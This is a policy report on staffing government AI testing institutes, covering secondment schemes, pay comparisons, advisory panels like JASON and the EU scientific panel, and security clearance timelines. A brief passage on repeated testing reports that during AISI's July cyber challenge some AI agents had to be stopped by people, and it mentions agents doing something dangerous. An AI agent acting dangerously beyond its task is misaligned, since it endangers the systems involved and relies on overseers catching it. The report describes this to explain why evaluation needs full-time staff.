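The Alan Turing Institute's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025) describes a British scheme that seconds researchers to AISI's parent department to build government software rather than test models. Fellows spend 12 months in the department, and the scheme reimburses their salary up to £85,000 a year. They need a British employer and a contract that lasts beyond the fellowship. These requirements exclude anyone working abroad and many junior researchers, whose university contracts are often short.

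The main American equivalent is based on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Federal agencies first used the act mostly to send staff to state and local governments, but since 1975 they have used it mostly to bring in university staff, according to *The Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program* (1989) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

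OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* allows a university researcher to be assigned to a federal agency for up to two years, with an extension of up to two more. The assignment can be full-time, part-time or occasional. The agency and the university sign an agreement, which OPM does not have to approve, and negotiate who pays. The agency can cover all, some or none of the cost. The agreement should guarantee that the researcher can return to the same job or one with comparable pay, duties and seniority.

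Most researchers who come under the Act do so on "detail", which means that they remain employed and paid by their university. They can then earn more than federal salary limits allow, because the agency can reimburse a university that pays more. Hours are also flexible. At OES, a research team in the General Services Administration, assignments have taken from 5 to 100 per cent of a person's time.

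Agencies like these assignments but seldom use them. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) examined four large agencies and found that outsiders on assignment made up less than 1 per cent of the civilian workforce at each. The Department of Energy started 70 assignments in five years, and DARPA, the defence department's advanced research agency, started 33. Officials said they could bring people in faster this way than by hiring or contracting, usually through existing professional relationships. Like Bletchley's recruitment through acquaintances, this is fast but probably draws on a somewhat narrow group of people.

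GAO also asked why agencies did not use the Act more, and found that many managers had never heard of it. DARPA cited its own salary limits, and NASA found that some universities could not afford their share of the cost. Some candidates turned down the Department of Energy because of legal limits on what they could do after leaving government. OPM lacked reliable figures for the whole government, so GAO could not say how common these problems were elsewhere.

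The Act covers universities, other governments and certain nonprofits, but not ordinary companies, where most new AI PhDs now go. It excludes graduate students, and participants must have held a career post for at least 90 days, which probably rules out many postdoctoral researchers. A visiting professor can lead a project and assign work but cannot formally assess a federal employee's performance. OPM also tells agencies not to offer these visitors permanent jobs, so the Act is a poor way to build a lasting team.

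The American institute relied on a loan of this kind in its first year. Stanford lent it Rob Reich, a political philosopher, who worked at the institute full-time from April 2024 to January 2025 at no cost to the government. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) does not name the Act, but his description fits it. He joked that costing nothing was one of his chief qualifications, because Congress had never given the institute its own funding and it ran on money left over in the Commerce Department's budget.

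Reich was using his sabbatical, paid leave that professors normally spend on their own research. He considered staying but left, partly because he wanted some of that time for his own projects and partly because the institute's future was uncertain. His free work helped a poorly funded institute grow, but his availability depended on the university calendar, and few junior academics could have offered to work on the same terms.

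### The US Tech Force

In December 2025, OPM launched a much larger scheme, the US Tech Force, to recruit about 1,000 technologists into government for terms of up to two years. The administration had pushed almost 20,000 technology workers out of federal jobs that year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). The scheme is mainly for people early in their careers and focuses more on modernising government computer systems than on testing frontier models. It is still a useful test of whether central recruitment can speed up government hiring.

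OPM screens the CVs and tests applicants' technical skills, and agencies then make the final choice, as Fortune (2025) reported at the launch. The agencies pay the salaries from their own budgets and hire under a power called Schedule A, which lets them skip rating and ranking every applicant. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, wanted the first group in place by the end of March 2026.

By mid-April, OPM was offering agencies more than 700 candidates, according to FedScoop. By May the scheme had made 180 to 200 hires, but only 10 people had started work. That number reached about 60 in June and about 500 as the scheme neared the end of its first year, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*. The intake is large by federal standards, but only half of what OPM had planned for the first group.

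Some of the delay arose because agencies were not used to choosing from central lists and personnel officials were unsure which rules applied. Processing new staff after they accepted also took a long time. Pete Waterman, an official at the General Services Administration, wrote in an August post that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult, and was temporarily suspended as a result. CAISI's direct-hire power would have removed the obstacle of veterans' preference.

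Splitting recruitment from employment has left selected candidates without federal jobs before. In the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which ended in 2025, OPM also chose finalists whom agencies could then hire. The Institute for Law & AI found that half of the finalists over the last ten years never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and some finalists probably found other work while they waited.

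Tech Force also takes on experienced managers who are on leave from private companies. The Justice Department agreed in March 2026 that they could keep deferred pay, such as shares they will receive later. The arrangement worries ethics experts, but without it a manager might have to give up a large sum to work for the government. In May only three or four managers were in the process of joining.

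### What the jobs pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) offers most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000. Its July 2026 job notice, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, splits this into base pay and a technical allowance, which lets AISI pay a specialist more without raising the base salary. A Level 5 engineer, for example, gets a base of £61,620 and an allowance of £43,380 to £53,380. Level 7, the highest, has the same £74,605 base as Level 6, with an allowance of £70,395.

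The job is outside the civil service's standard pay framework for digital staff, on the grounds that it needs deep expertise in frontier AI. The government contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary to the employee's pension, but nothing on the allowance. At Level 7 the contribution is about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if the rate applied to the full salary. Paying an allowance is therefore cheaper for the government than raising base salary, but it leaves the employee with a smaller pension. Secondees may get different benefits.

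CAISI offered research scientists $120,579 to $195,200 in a December 2025 notice, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) raised the range slightly, to $121,785–$197,200. Tech Force pays $150,000 to $200,000, so a recent college graduate can earn more there than an AI scientist at the bottom of CAISI's scale.

The comparison with universities and companies uses a British academic salary of £85,000, which is the most that the Turing fellowship will reimburse and more than many lecturers earn. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* estimates that new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the cap on most federal salaries, and that senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. The cap was $195,200 in 2025, so the comparison uses $390,400 and $976,000 for company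 pay. The table converts dollars at an assumed rate of $1.35 to the pound.

| Position | Annual pay | In pounds | Multiple of the academic's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| British academic in this example | £85,000 | £85,000 | 1.0 |
| CAISI scientist, bottom of range | $120,579 | £89,300 | 1.1 |
| AISI Level 5, bottom of range | £105,000 | £105,000 | 1.2 |
| CAISI scientist, top of range | $195,200 | £144,600 | 1.7 |
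| AISI Level 7 | £145,000 | £145,000 | 1.7 |
| AI company, new PhD | $390,400 | £289,200 | 3.4 |
| AI company, senior researcher | $976,000 | £723,000 | 8.5 |

The British academic would gain at least £20,000 by moving to AISI at Level 5. A new PhD at an AI company would lose about half their pay by moving to the top of either institute's scale, and a senior researcher there would lose about four-fifths. The two institutes' top salaries are almost the same at this exchange rate, so AISI's advantage in recruitment probably comes from something other than its maximum pay.

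The company figures are rough. They include shares, whose value can fall, and they describe the American market, where pay is often higher than in London. The Federation was also arguing for a new laboratory outside federal pay rules, so it had a reason to stress the gap. American professors usually earn more than British ones, and some would get little or no raise by joining CAISI. But even if the company estimates were a third too high, a new PhD would still earn much less at either institute than at a company.

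### What attracts academics and what puts them off

The best thing the AI Security Institute (AISI) can offer academics is resources and contacts that universities can rarely provide. Its *Expression of Interest* promises researchers access to several frontier models before release, ample computing power and direct contact with the prime minister's office. Staff can publish and work with outside researchers, and they have no commercial product to support. The document is a recruitment notice, so it shows the institute at its best, but AISI does routinely evaluate models before deployment, and its staff regularly publish research.

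Permission to publish may also attract people from companies. The Federation of American Scientists reports that many leading industry researchers have looked for university posts, despite much lower salaries, because they want more freedom in their research. A government institute could appeal to the same people if it let them choose some of their own research questions. The work of CAISI's applied team includes research papers for publication.

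A government job can be risky for a junior academic. An American assistant professor usually has about six years to earn tenure, mostly through published research, and a two-year assignment could take a third of that time. Some universities pause the tenure clock during leave. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act protects the person's job, but a tenure committee may still hold a gap in publications against the candidate. The risk is greater if the work turns out to be too sensitive to publish.

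The university also has to cover the absent professor's teaching. If the agency reimburses the salary, the university can use the money to hire a temporary lecturer, who can often take over a course. Finding someone to supervise the professor's doctoral students is harder, because they may depend on the professor's expertise and contacts. Part-time assignments make it easier for the professor to keep supervising them, but a tester who comes in one day a week cannot easily run an evaluation when a developer provides a model for only a short time.

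Rules about nationality and residence also limit who can take these jobs. CAISI's December notice required US citizenship and offered jobs only in Washington or San Francisco. AISI accepts applicants of any nationality, but some jobs require a higher security clearance and normally five years' residence in Britain. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies cover some moving costs, but not the cost of selling a house. A researcher with a family may find a one-year secondment in another city less practical than a permanent move.

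Because of these obstacles, secondments best suit established professors, who have secure jobs to return to and less need to publish quickly. Some can also use a sabbatical. Direct hiring suits people who have just finished a doctorate or are ready to leave academia. An institute that relied on only one route would miss many of the people it needs.

### Who stays

Staff stayed at Bletchley during the war out of duty and because they lacked alternatives, and many left when it ended. Of the four men who wrote to Churchill, only Alexander made a career in codebreaking. The AI institutes have to keep staff whom companies are trying to hire, and the public evidence of how well they do so is mostly individual accounts.

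Reich said in March 2025, two months into the new administration, that the great majority of the staff the American institute had hired under President Biden were still there. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, and a few others had left, by their own choice as far as he knew. Reich himself had left in January, so his account was second-hand and covered only a short period. He also feared that the government's broad dismissals of recently hired staff would accidentally include people at the institute. CAISI has had further upheaval since then, including the removal of its director in April 2026.

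People move between the institutes and AI companies in both directions. Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI before joining the American institute, and Kelly later left for Anthropic. Some of AISI's senior scientists had also worked at AI companies. These examples are all senior people, and the engineers who build and run the tests may behave differently. Annual figures on how many technical staff leave, and where they go, would be much better evidence.

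Some turnover is deliberate. Tech Force does not expect its recruits to stay after two years, and its partner companies promise to consider them for jobs. The Institute for Law & AI suggests giving people who complete the scheme up to three years in which to apply for permanent federal posts without competing against the public. A researcher could then spend time in industry and return fairly easily. This would work best for an evaluation team if a few permanent staff stayed throughout, because someone has to remember how earlier tests worked and why the team trusted their results.

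## Part-time advisers and expert panels

Many professors can't leave their students and laboratories for even a year, but they may be willing to give a government a few weeks each summer, half of every week, or some days on a panel. Part-time advisers give the government less time than full-time secondees do, so it has to choose its questions carefully.

### JASON's summer studies

JASON is a group of American academics with security clearances who answer technical questions for the US government. It grew out of a 1958 summer study of military problems, held soon after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. About 20 physicists, mostly theorists, founded the group in January 1960. Mildred Goldberger, the wife of one founder, named it after the hero of the Greek myth, so the name isn't an acronym.

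JASON chooses its own members. According to *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011), only its managers, whom the group also appoints, can invite a scientist to join or ask one to leave. Members can otherwise stay as long as they like. The Pentagon picks most of its other scientific advisers, often from the defence industry. It cannot fill JASON with its allies in the same way, although new members still need a government clearance.

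The Nautilus Institute counted 50 JASON members in 2002, and Finkbeiner put the number at 30 to 40 in 2011. WAMC's *After Pentagon Ends Contract* reported about 60 in 2019, and a Pentagon notice of May 2026, copied in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, refers to about 70. Some of these counts may include semi-retired senior advisers, so it is unclear how much the group has grown.

JASON takes questions from government agencies that are willing to pay for the answers. Its leaders work with the agency to make each question specific enough to answer, and they turn down questions about policy or social science. The members traditionally spend six weeks of the summer on these studies in La Jolla, California. They work mainly from equations and basic scientific principles, and only occasionally do experiments. In 2011, JASON had between five and ten sponsors and more requests than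 it could accept.

All of JASON's members had top-secret clearances in 2011, and half to three-quarters of their studies were classified. JASON can therefore review secret programmes that most outside scientists never see. Its members consider this their most useful role, because small groups of government scientists working in isolation can make mistakes that nobody notices.

Some of JASON's reports have had visible effects. The Pentagon cancelled the Army's electric rail gun project after JASON found that nobody could realistically make one small enough to fit on a tank. A 1995 JASON study concluded that the United States could judge its nuclear weapons reliable without exploding any, which helped President Clinton sign a treaty banning nuclear tests. More recently, JASON examined strange sounds that American diplomats in Havana had linked to their illnesses. It attributed the sounds to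 crickets rather than a microwave weapon.

These examples probably make JASON look more successful than a full record would. The group does not formally track what happens to its studies, and most end up in classified programmes. Sponsors told Finkbeiner that the members were objective and clever, if sometimes arrogant and naive, but the sponsors would rarely give real examples. The members believe they have saved the government billions of dollars, but that figure is their own guess.

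Advisers who are chosen independently can also start with strong views of their own. In 1967 four members of the JASON advisory group wrote a report on the possible use of small nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and found that using them would be disastrous for the United States if the other side did the same. One of the four, the physicist Steven Weinberg, later admitted that they had largely expected this conclusion. He would not have helped, for ethical reasons, if he had expected a different one. The report may well have been right.

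JASON's biggest practical problem in 2011 was getting its members to turn up. It paid them $850 a day in 2004, or about $25,500 for six five-day weeks, but they could earn ten times that by consulting for industry. The work also takes up much of the summer, when academics do their own research. Some members came only four days a week or skipped a summer, which annoyed their colleagues because the group does much of its thinking in long arguments.

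### Who can close JASON down

JASON controls its membership but depends on the government for its contract. In 2002 the defence research agency DARPA told it to accept three new members. JASON refused because the candidates did not meet its standards, and DARPA ended the relationship. DARPA had supplied nearly half of JASON's budget, and the other agencies had paid for their studies through the DARPA contract, so one sponsor's decision threatened all JASON's work.

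JASON's supporters, including Congressman Rush Holt, appealed to more senior officials. The Pentagon office that oversaw DARPA gave the group a new contract in June 2002. Finkbeiner wrote in 2011 that JASON's position seemed secure.

The Pentagon tried to end the arrangement eight years later. Its research office had invited bids for a new contract to manage JASON and planned to announce the winner in mid-March 2019. On 28 March, two days before the old contract expired, the office cancelled the competition. An official quoted by the Federation of American Scientists said the office had offered to pay for a single study instead, without the structure that let other agencies commission their own. The official did not know why, and the research office refused to discuss it. *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (Defense News, 2019) reported that the department had not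 ruled out asking the group for advice again.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, kept JASON going with an eight-month contract. Congress then directed the Pentagon to use JASON "on an ongoing basis". When the Pentagon still requested no money for the group, the House of Representatives added $3 million for its overheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides* (2020). JASON survived because it had a second customer and supporters in Congress, and a new panel of AI experts would have neither at first.

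In February 2021 the Pentagon awarded a new contract, worth up to $47 million, to MITRE, the nonprofit that already managed JASON. HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010* shows that MITRE was the only bidder. An extension let the Pentagon place orders under the contract until 27 August 2026. In May 2026 the Pentagon began looking for a university-affiliated centre or an FFRDC (a research centre that a university or nonprofit runs for the government) to manage JASON next.

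JASON's current support order runs until 28 February 2027 and is worth up to $7.0 million, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026). That is about $100,000 for each of the 70 members. The group was therefore still operating in late 2026, but it needs a new contract to continue for long.

### The Heilbronn Institute

Britain's Heilbronn Institute for Mathematical Research gets much more time from each academic than JASON does. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, set it up with the University of Bristol in 2005. Its research fellows spend half their time on work of interest to GCHQ, much of it classified, and the other half on their own research. In a working year of 220 days, a fellow would give GCHQ about 110 days, compared with 30 for a JASON member who attended the whole summer.

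Fellows apply for an academic post but must also pass government vetting, so GCHQ has more control over who joins than JASON's sponsors do. Once vetted, fellows can work on secret problems that a university department could not take on. The post also gives young mathematicians protected time to publish and build an academic career, which a full-time job at GCHQ would not.

GCHQ chooses the general direction of the classified half. A problem book it wrote for the institute in 2011, which the website Boing Boing published in 2016 after a leak, shows how this can work. The book introduced researchers to GCHQ's data-mining problems and set out open questions for them to work on. A mathematician with no background in intelligence needs this kind of introduction, and writing it forces the agency to work out what it wants to know.

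The fellows produce classified results for GCHQ and also publish ordinary mathematical papers. Outsiders can judge only the papers, so they can't tell whether GCHQ gets good value from the classified half of their work. GCHQ could close the institute by withdrawing its money, and the university could also pull out.

An AI testing institute could use the same arrangement for research that takes months, such as finding better statistical methods for small samples. The arrangement would work less well for urgent tests because fellows, like part-time secondees, can't always drop their university duties at short notice.

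### The EU's scientific panel

Article 68 of the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, requires the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to set up a scientific panel of independent experts to support enforcement. The Commission selects the members. In 2025 it capped the panel at 60 and invited applications for renewable two-year terms.

Members must be independent of every company that provides AI systems or general-purpose AI models, take no instructions from anyone, and declare their interests publicly. The Act is meant to secure independence by restricting whom the Commission may choose, whereas JASON's sponsors do not choose its members at all. The EU's rule is easier for outsiders to check, but it excludes many people with recent experience of building frontier models.

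The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. It helps develop evaluation methods and advises on which models pose a "systemic risk", a legal category that brings extra duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. National regulators can also ask it for help.

Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" on its own initiative if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model, and can eventually require changes, but it does not have to act on the alert.

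The quality of an alert depends on the evidence the experts can get, and the panel has no right of its own to inspect an unreleased model or a company's internal records. It can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but it has to justify the request, and the Commission decides whether to send it. The Commission may also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. Otherwise, the members have to rely largely on published research and their own tests of public models, so they may learn of a danger only after a model is released.

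The provisions on alerts and investigations began to apply on 2 August 2026. By late 2026 the panel had been able to use its strongest power for only a few months, too short a time to judge whether its members will challenge a large developer or whether the Commission will act if they do. The panel has better legal protection than JASON because the Commission can decline to renew a member's term but can't abolish the panel without a change in the law.

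### The American presidential advisers' study

In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that coordinates US AI policy, held its first meeting and agreed to commission a much broader report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" among the report's subjects.

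The President controls the council's membership. President Trump established the present council by executive order and appointed its first members, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). Asianet Newsable reports that the study will draw on other experts, including Nobel laureates. They could widen the range of opinion, but the council would still decide what to do with their advice.

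One of its leaders is also involved with the body that asked for the study. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly the President's chief adviser on AI, co-chairs the council and is an outside participant in the Force, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. This may help the council's findings reach decision-makers. It will also make the study less independent than a JASON report, because Sacks will help assess risks that his own earlier policies were meant to address.

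The Force has 120 days to produce its own report, although it can extend the deadline. That leaves little time to recruit experts and agree on a broad assessment, yet AI could advance considerably before the report is finished. At the doubling rate AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow by nearly 80 per cent in 120 days. The council would do better to recommend how the government should measure risks than to rank the models available when it starts.

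President Biden's council discussed its April 2024 AI report in public for nearly an hour and then approved it unanimously, according to FedScoop's *Scientists must be empowered — not replaced — by AI*. Biden had asked how AI could help research on major social and global problems, and the council replied with recommendations on shared data, funding and responsible use. An open discussion lets outsiders hear the advisers' reasons, but a group that needs to examine intelligence or an unreleased model has to do some of its work in private.

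The new study also needs good test results. CAISI would be the obvious source, but by November it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The White House confirmed that month that Trump had commissioned the risk report. When the Force met AI companies on 3 December, however, the White House's statement covered deadlines for outside audits and internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

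### What part-time experts can and cannot do

Part-time experts are most useful for judging whether a method or a claim makes sense. JASON's members, for example, did not have to build a rail gun to see why one would not fit on a tank. They also had no job in the programme to protect. One sponsor told Finkbeiner that an agency's own advisory board might politely recommend more research on a technology that did not work, whereas JASON would say it did not work.

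AI evaluation raises many similar questions. Before testers spend months building a network, a panel could examine whether ten attempts are enough to compare two models, or whether an attack on a network without defenders is good evidence of what would happen at a real company. Review won't catch every mistake; for example, AISI's Zero Energy range had a misconfigured router even though the NCSC had helped to review its design.

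Outside experts can also help officials turn a broad question into one they can test. "Could this model help someone make a biological weapon?" is too broad for a study of a few weeks. A panel could instead ask, for example, whether untrained volunteers complete a particular laboratory procedure more often with the model than with an ordinary web search. JASON insists on narrowing the question in this way before it accepts a study. The presidential council has a much wider brief, so it will have to narrow its questions itself or risk producing general advice that nobody can test.

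JASON's way of working doesn't transfer completely to AI. A physicist can often use established laws to show that a machine won't work, but nobody has equally reliable laws for predicting what a new AI model can do. An expert who trusts theory too much may dismiss an ability that a simple test would reveal. Part-time advisers on AI therefore need recent test results, and preferably a chance to use the models themselves.

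Repeated testing is hard to combine with another job. AISI tested one version of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and a stronger one in May, and a group that did its main work in the summer would have missed both. The Pentagon now expects JASON to meet at least four times a year, but that could still leave long gaps. Testers also have to repair broken software, read records of failed attempts and respond when an agent does something dangerous. During AISI's July cyber challenge, people had to step in to stop some of the agents, which a professor who had gone back to teaching could not have done.

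Experience can partly make up for limited time. JASON's incoming head in 2011, the biochemist Gerald Joyce, had been a member for 14 years, which was still below the median length of membership. Long-serving members can remember why an earlier programme failed, even after the officials who ran it have moved on. The EU panel could build similar knowledge if the Commission renews enough of its members, but two-year terms make this less certain. Long membership also has a drawback, because a group that chooses its own successors may be slow to bring in new kinds of expertise. JASON began adding scientists from outside physics in the 1970s only after some acrimony, and in 2011 only 10 per cent of its members were women.

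Even a part-time group needs full-time support staff. JASON's managers arrange travel, prepare proposals, look after classified documents and coordinate the final reports. Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026) adds that they must run a secure facility and manage clearances for highly restricted programmes. HigherGov estimates that the current support order pays for the equivalent of 38 full-time staff, or more than one for every two members. If a government recruited eminent AI advisers without paying for this support, they would spend much of their limited time on administration.

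## Security clearance

Researchers who join a government team, by whatever route, may be unable to do some of its work until they have a security clearance. They can't get one in advance, because in both the United States and Britain an agency or approved employer has to sponsor the application and confirm that the job requires clearance.

### From application to decision

The two main American clearance levels are Secret and Top Secret, which reflect how much damage a leak could do. Once a sponsor chooses the level, the applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, debts, drug use, foreign travel and foreign contacts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) usually investigates. It is responsible for 85 per cent of federal clearance decisions, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025). Its investigators check criminal, credit and other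 records, and for Top Secret they also interview the applicant and people who know them.

An official called an adjudicator then weighs the findings against 13 published guidelines, which cover concerns such as foreign influence, money and drugs. An applicant who faces refusal receives the reasons in writing and can reply and appeal. Employees of contractors can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. Applicants rarely succeed in court, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance.

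The checks continue after approval. Investigators used to repeat the whole process every few years, but DCSA ended nearly all of these reinvestigations in June 2026. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers search official records for new problems, such as an arrest, and alert security staff.

In Britain, the department offering the job chooses the clearance level, and UK Security Vetting (UKSV), part of the Cabinet Office, does the checks. The Institute for Government's *Government security vetting* sets out what each level involves. Anyone with access to government information or buildings needs the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which covers identity, criminal record and the right to work. The Security Check (SC) adds a questionnaire, a search of MI5's records and a credit check. It allows regular access to Secret material and supervised access to Top Secret.

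Developed Vetting (DV) allows regular, unsupervised access to Top Secret material. A vetting officer reviews the applicant's finances in full, interviews them at length about subjects including relationships and drug use, and speaks to people who know them well.

Neither SC nor DV has a fixed pass mark, and an assessor considers how open the applicant has been about a problem. Jarvis (2026), in *Public Appointments*, told Parliament for the government that UKSV advises but the department is accountable for the appointment and its risks. A person who fails can ask for an internal review and then go to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel. But the panel does not hear cases from new recruits, so an academic applying for a first government job usually can't use it.

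### How long clearance takes

The American government publishes two sets of figures that look contradictory but cover different cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) covers the whole government, but its end-to-end times leave out the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports DCSA's figures for contractors' employees, which include every case. Britain publishes only targets. UKSV aims to finish 85 per cent of cases within a set time, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (January 2023).

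| Clearance | What the figure measures | Days |
|---|---|---|
| US Secret | Average, whole government, fastest 90%, January–March 2026 | 85 |
| US Top Secret | Average, whole government, fastest 90%, January–March 2026 | 148 |
| US Secret | Average, contractors' staff, all cases, mid-2026 | 197 |
| US Top Secret | Average, contractors' staff, all cases, mid-2026 | 243 |
| British SC | Target for 85% of cases | 25 |
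| British DV | Target for 85% of cases | 95 |

The whole-government averages also include large numbers of military recruits, according to ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026). A university that does secret research under contract counts as a contractor, so its staff should probably expect to wait closer to 243 days than 148. The whole-government figures may be a better guide for someone whom CAISI hires directly. All these figures need some caution, because GAO found that more than 60 per cent of the data it selected from the government's oversight of clearances in 2024 was not reliable enough, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (2026).

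Contractors wait longer for the clearance decision than for the investigation. Of the 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, starting the case takes 20, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. Hiring more investigators would therefore not shorten the longest stage.

The British targets are a poor guide to how long an applicant will wait. United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV) began missing them in 2021, when demand for developed vetting (DV) ran 57 per cent above forecast, and in late 2022 it had 877 staff but needed 1,145. It has since recovered. But when an MP asked for the average times in November 2025, the minister replied only that UKSV was meeting its targets (Jarvis 2025, *Vetting*). The Institute for Government warns that DV can take more than six months, which can happen even when UKSV meets its target, because the target allows 15 per cent of cases to overrun.

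Australia is more open than Britain about how long vetting takes. Its vetting agency, AGSVA (2026), publishes median times for each clearance level. In November 2026 these were 70 days for the level that gives access to Secret material and 105 days for the ordinary Top Secret level. Publishing a British average seems unlikely to help a spy, and it would help an institute plan.

### Starting early, and where the work happens

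American agencies can let people start work after a preliminary decision based on their forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks. In April to June 2026, these decisions took an average of 11 days at the Secret tier and 24 at the Top Secret tier. About 80 per cent of people vetted start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). That share includes people in jobs that involve no classified information, and only about half of agencies had supplied data in the previous quarter.

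A researcher who has permission to start work still needs an interim clearance to read classified information. The government can grant one while the investigation continues and withdraw it if something worrying turns up. Interim clearances usually don't cover the most closely held intelligence, such as reports that could reveal a source. An AI tester could therefore start testing public models in the first month but might wait much longer for intelligence on a particular hostile group.

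British politicians have recently turned against letting people start work before they are cleared. The government announced Peter Mandelson as ambassador to Washington before his vetting was complete, and the appointment ended in scandal. In 2026 the government suspended the Foreign Office's right to overrule UKSV's recommendations, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee then called for no public appointment to go ahead until the person had the right clearance. The MPs were thinking of ambassadors, but if departments applied the same rule to every scientist, they would lose a useful way to start people on unclassified work while they wait for clearance.

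A cleared researcher also needs an approved place to work. An American university or company that handles classified contracts must have a facility clearance. To grant one, the government vets the organization's senior managers and checks for foreign ownership or control. The most sensitive intelligence stays in specially built rooms where phones are banned. British contractors need similar approval before they can keep Secret material on their premises.

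These rules are particularly hard to apply to AI. A mathematician can do a lot with paper and an ordinary computer in a secure room, but a frontier model needs powerful hardware, which is usually in a company's data centre. If the test questions are classified, the government has to run the model on an approved network or rewrite the questions so they reveal no secrets. Running the model on such a network is seldom easy on a campus with open buildings and many foreign students.

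### Why many AI researchers don't qualify

With rare exceptions, only American citizens can get an American security clearance. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2021* found that international students earned 64.3 per cent of new AI doctorates in North America in 2019. Among top researchers at American institutions in 2022, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States, according to MacroPolo, a research group that tracked authors at a leading AI conference. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and some of these researchers have since become American citizens. But a new graduate on a student visa must normally get permanent residence and then wait another five years to apply for citizenship, so speeding up clearance investigations would not make that person available soon.

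Dual nationality does not by itself disqualify an American. Adjudicators look for signs of a conflict, such as relatives whom a foreign government could pressure. The questionnaire also covers close and continuing contacts with foreigners, which for an academic can mean former students, co-authors and friends in several countries. These contacts are not suspicious, but investigators may have to look into them, which takes time.

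British employers care more about residence, because UK Security Vetting (UKSV) needs records it can check. In *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, a job notice from early 2026, the AI Security Institute says it prefers candidates who are eligible for Security Check (SC) clearance, which it says typically requires living in Britain for the last two years. The person hired may also need Developed Vetting (DV), which the institute says requires around five years. Because the institute has no nationality rule, it can hire a foreign researcher for open work and keep the stricter requirements for posts that need them.

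The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, was much stricter. In June 2026 it advertised for an engineer to help study how attackers might use AI, and required applicants to be eligible for Developed Vetting (DV). They had to give their current nationality, nationality at birth and birthplace, including the town, and explain any time spent outside Britain in the past ten years. The institute warned that foreign connections or a former nationality could restrict eligibility. A researcher who had been British for 20 years could therefore still be ineligible, and would probably learn this only after applying.

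### Frisch and Peierls

In early 1940, physicists at the University of Birmingham were developing the magnetron for radar. Otto Frisch, an Austrian, and Rudolf Peierls, who was born in Germany and became British only that year, were at the same university. Both had fled the Nazis, but Britain classed them as enemy aliens and kept them off secret radar work. They could still work on uranium, because that research was not yet important enough to be closed to them.

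In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote a memorandum arguing that a few kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would be enough for a bomb. Their figure was too low, since a bare sphere needs about 50 kilograms, but they were right that an aircraft could carry such a weapon. Their colleague Mark Oliphant passed the memorandum to Henry Tizard, and the government formed a committee to study it. At first the committee would not let them take part in discussions of their own idea. Peierls objected, and officials gave them places on a technical subcommittee.

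Frisch and Peierls were able to work on uranium because officials had not recognised its importance, so the security rules deserve no credit for their discovery. The two might well have been useful on radar too. If officials had guarded uranium as closely as radar, the ban on foreigners would probably have delayed Britain in learning that a bomb was feasible. Restricting who can test AI carries a similar risk, because nobody knows in advance which researcher will spot a new danger, or in which part of the subject.

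### Oppenheimer's two decisions

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the American physicist who led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, had close ties to Communists. His wife, his brother and a former girlfriend had all belonged to the party. Army security officers did not want to clear him, and he began running the laboratory without a full clearance. In July 1943 General Leslie Groves, who commanded the atomic programme, ordered the officers to clear him whatever information they had, because he was "absolutely essential to the project".

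The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the atomic bomb programme after the war, cleared J. Robert Oppenheimer again in 1947. By 1953 he had made powerful enemies, partly by advising against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended his clearance that December. After a hearing in the spring of 1954, a three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed by four to one on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

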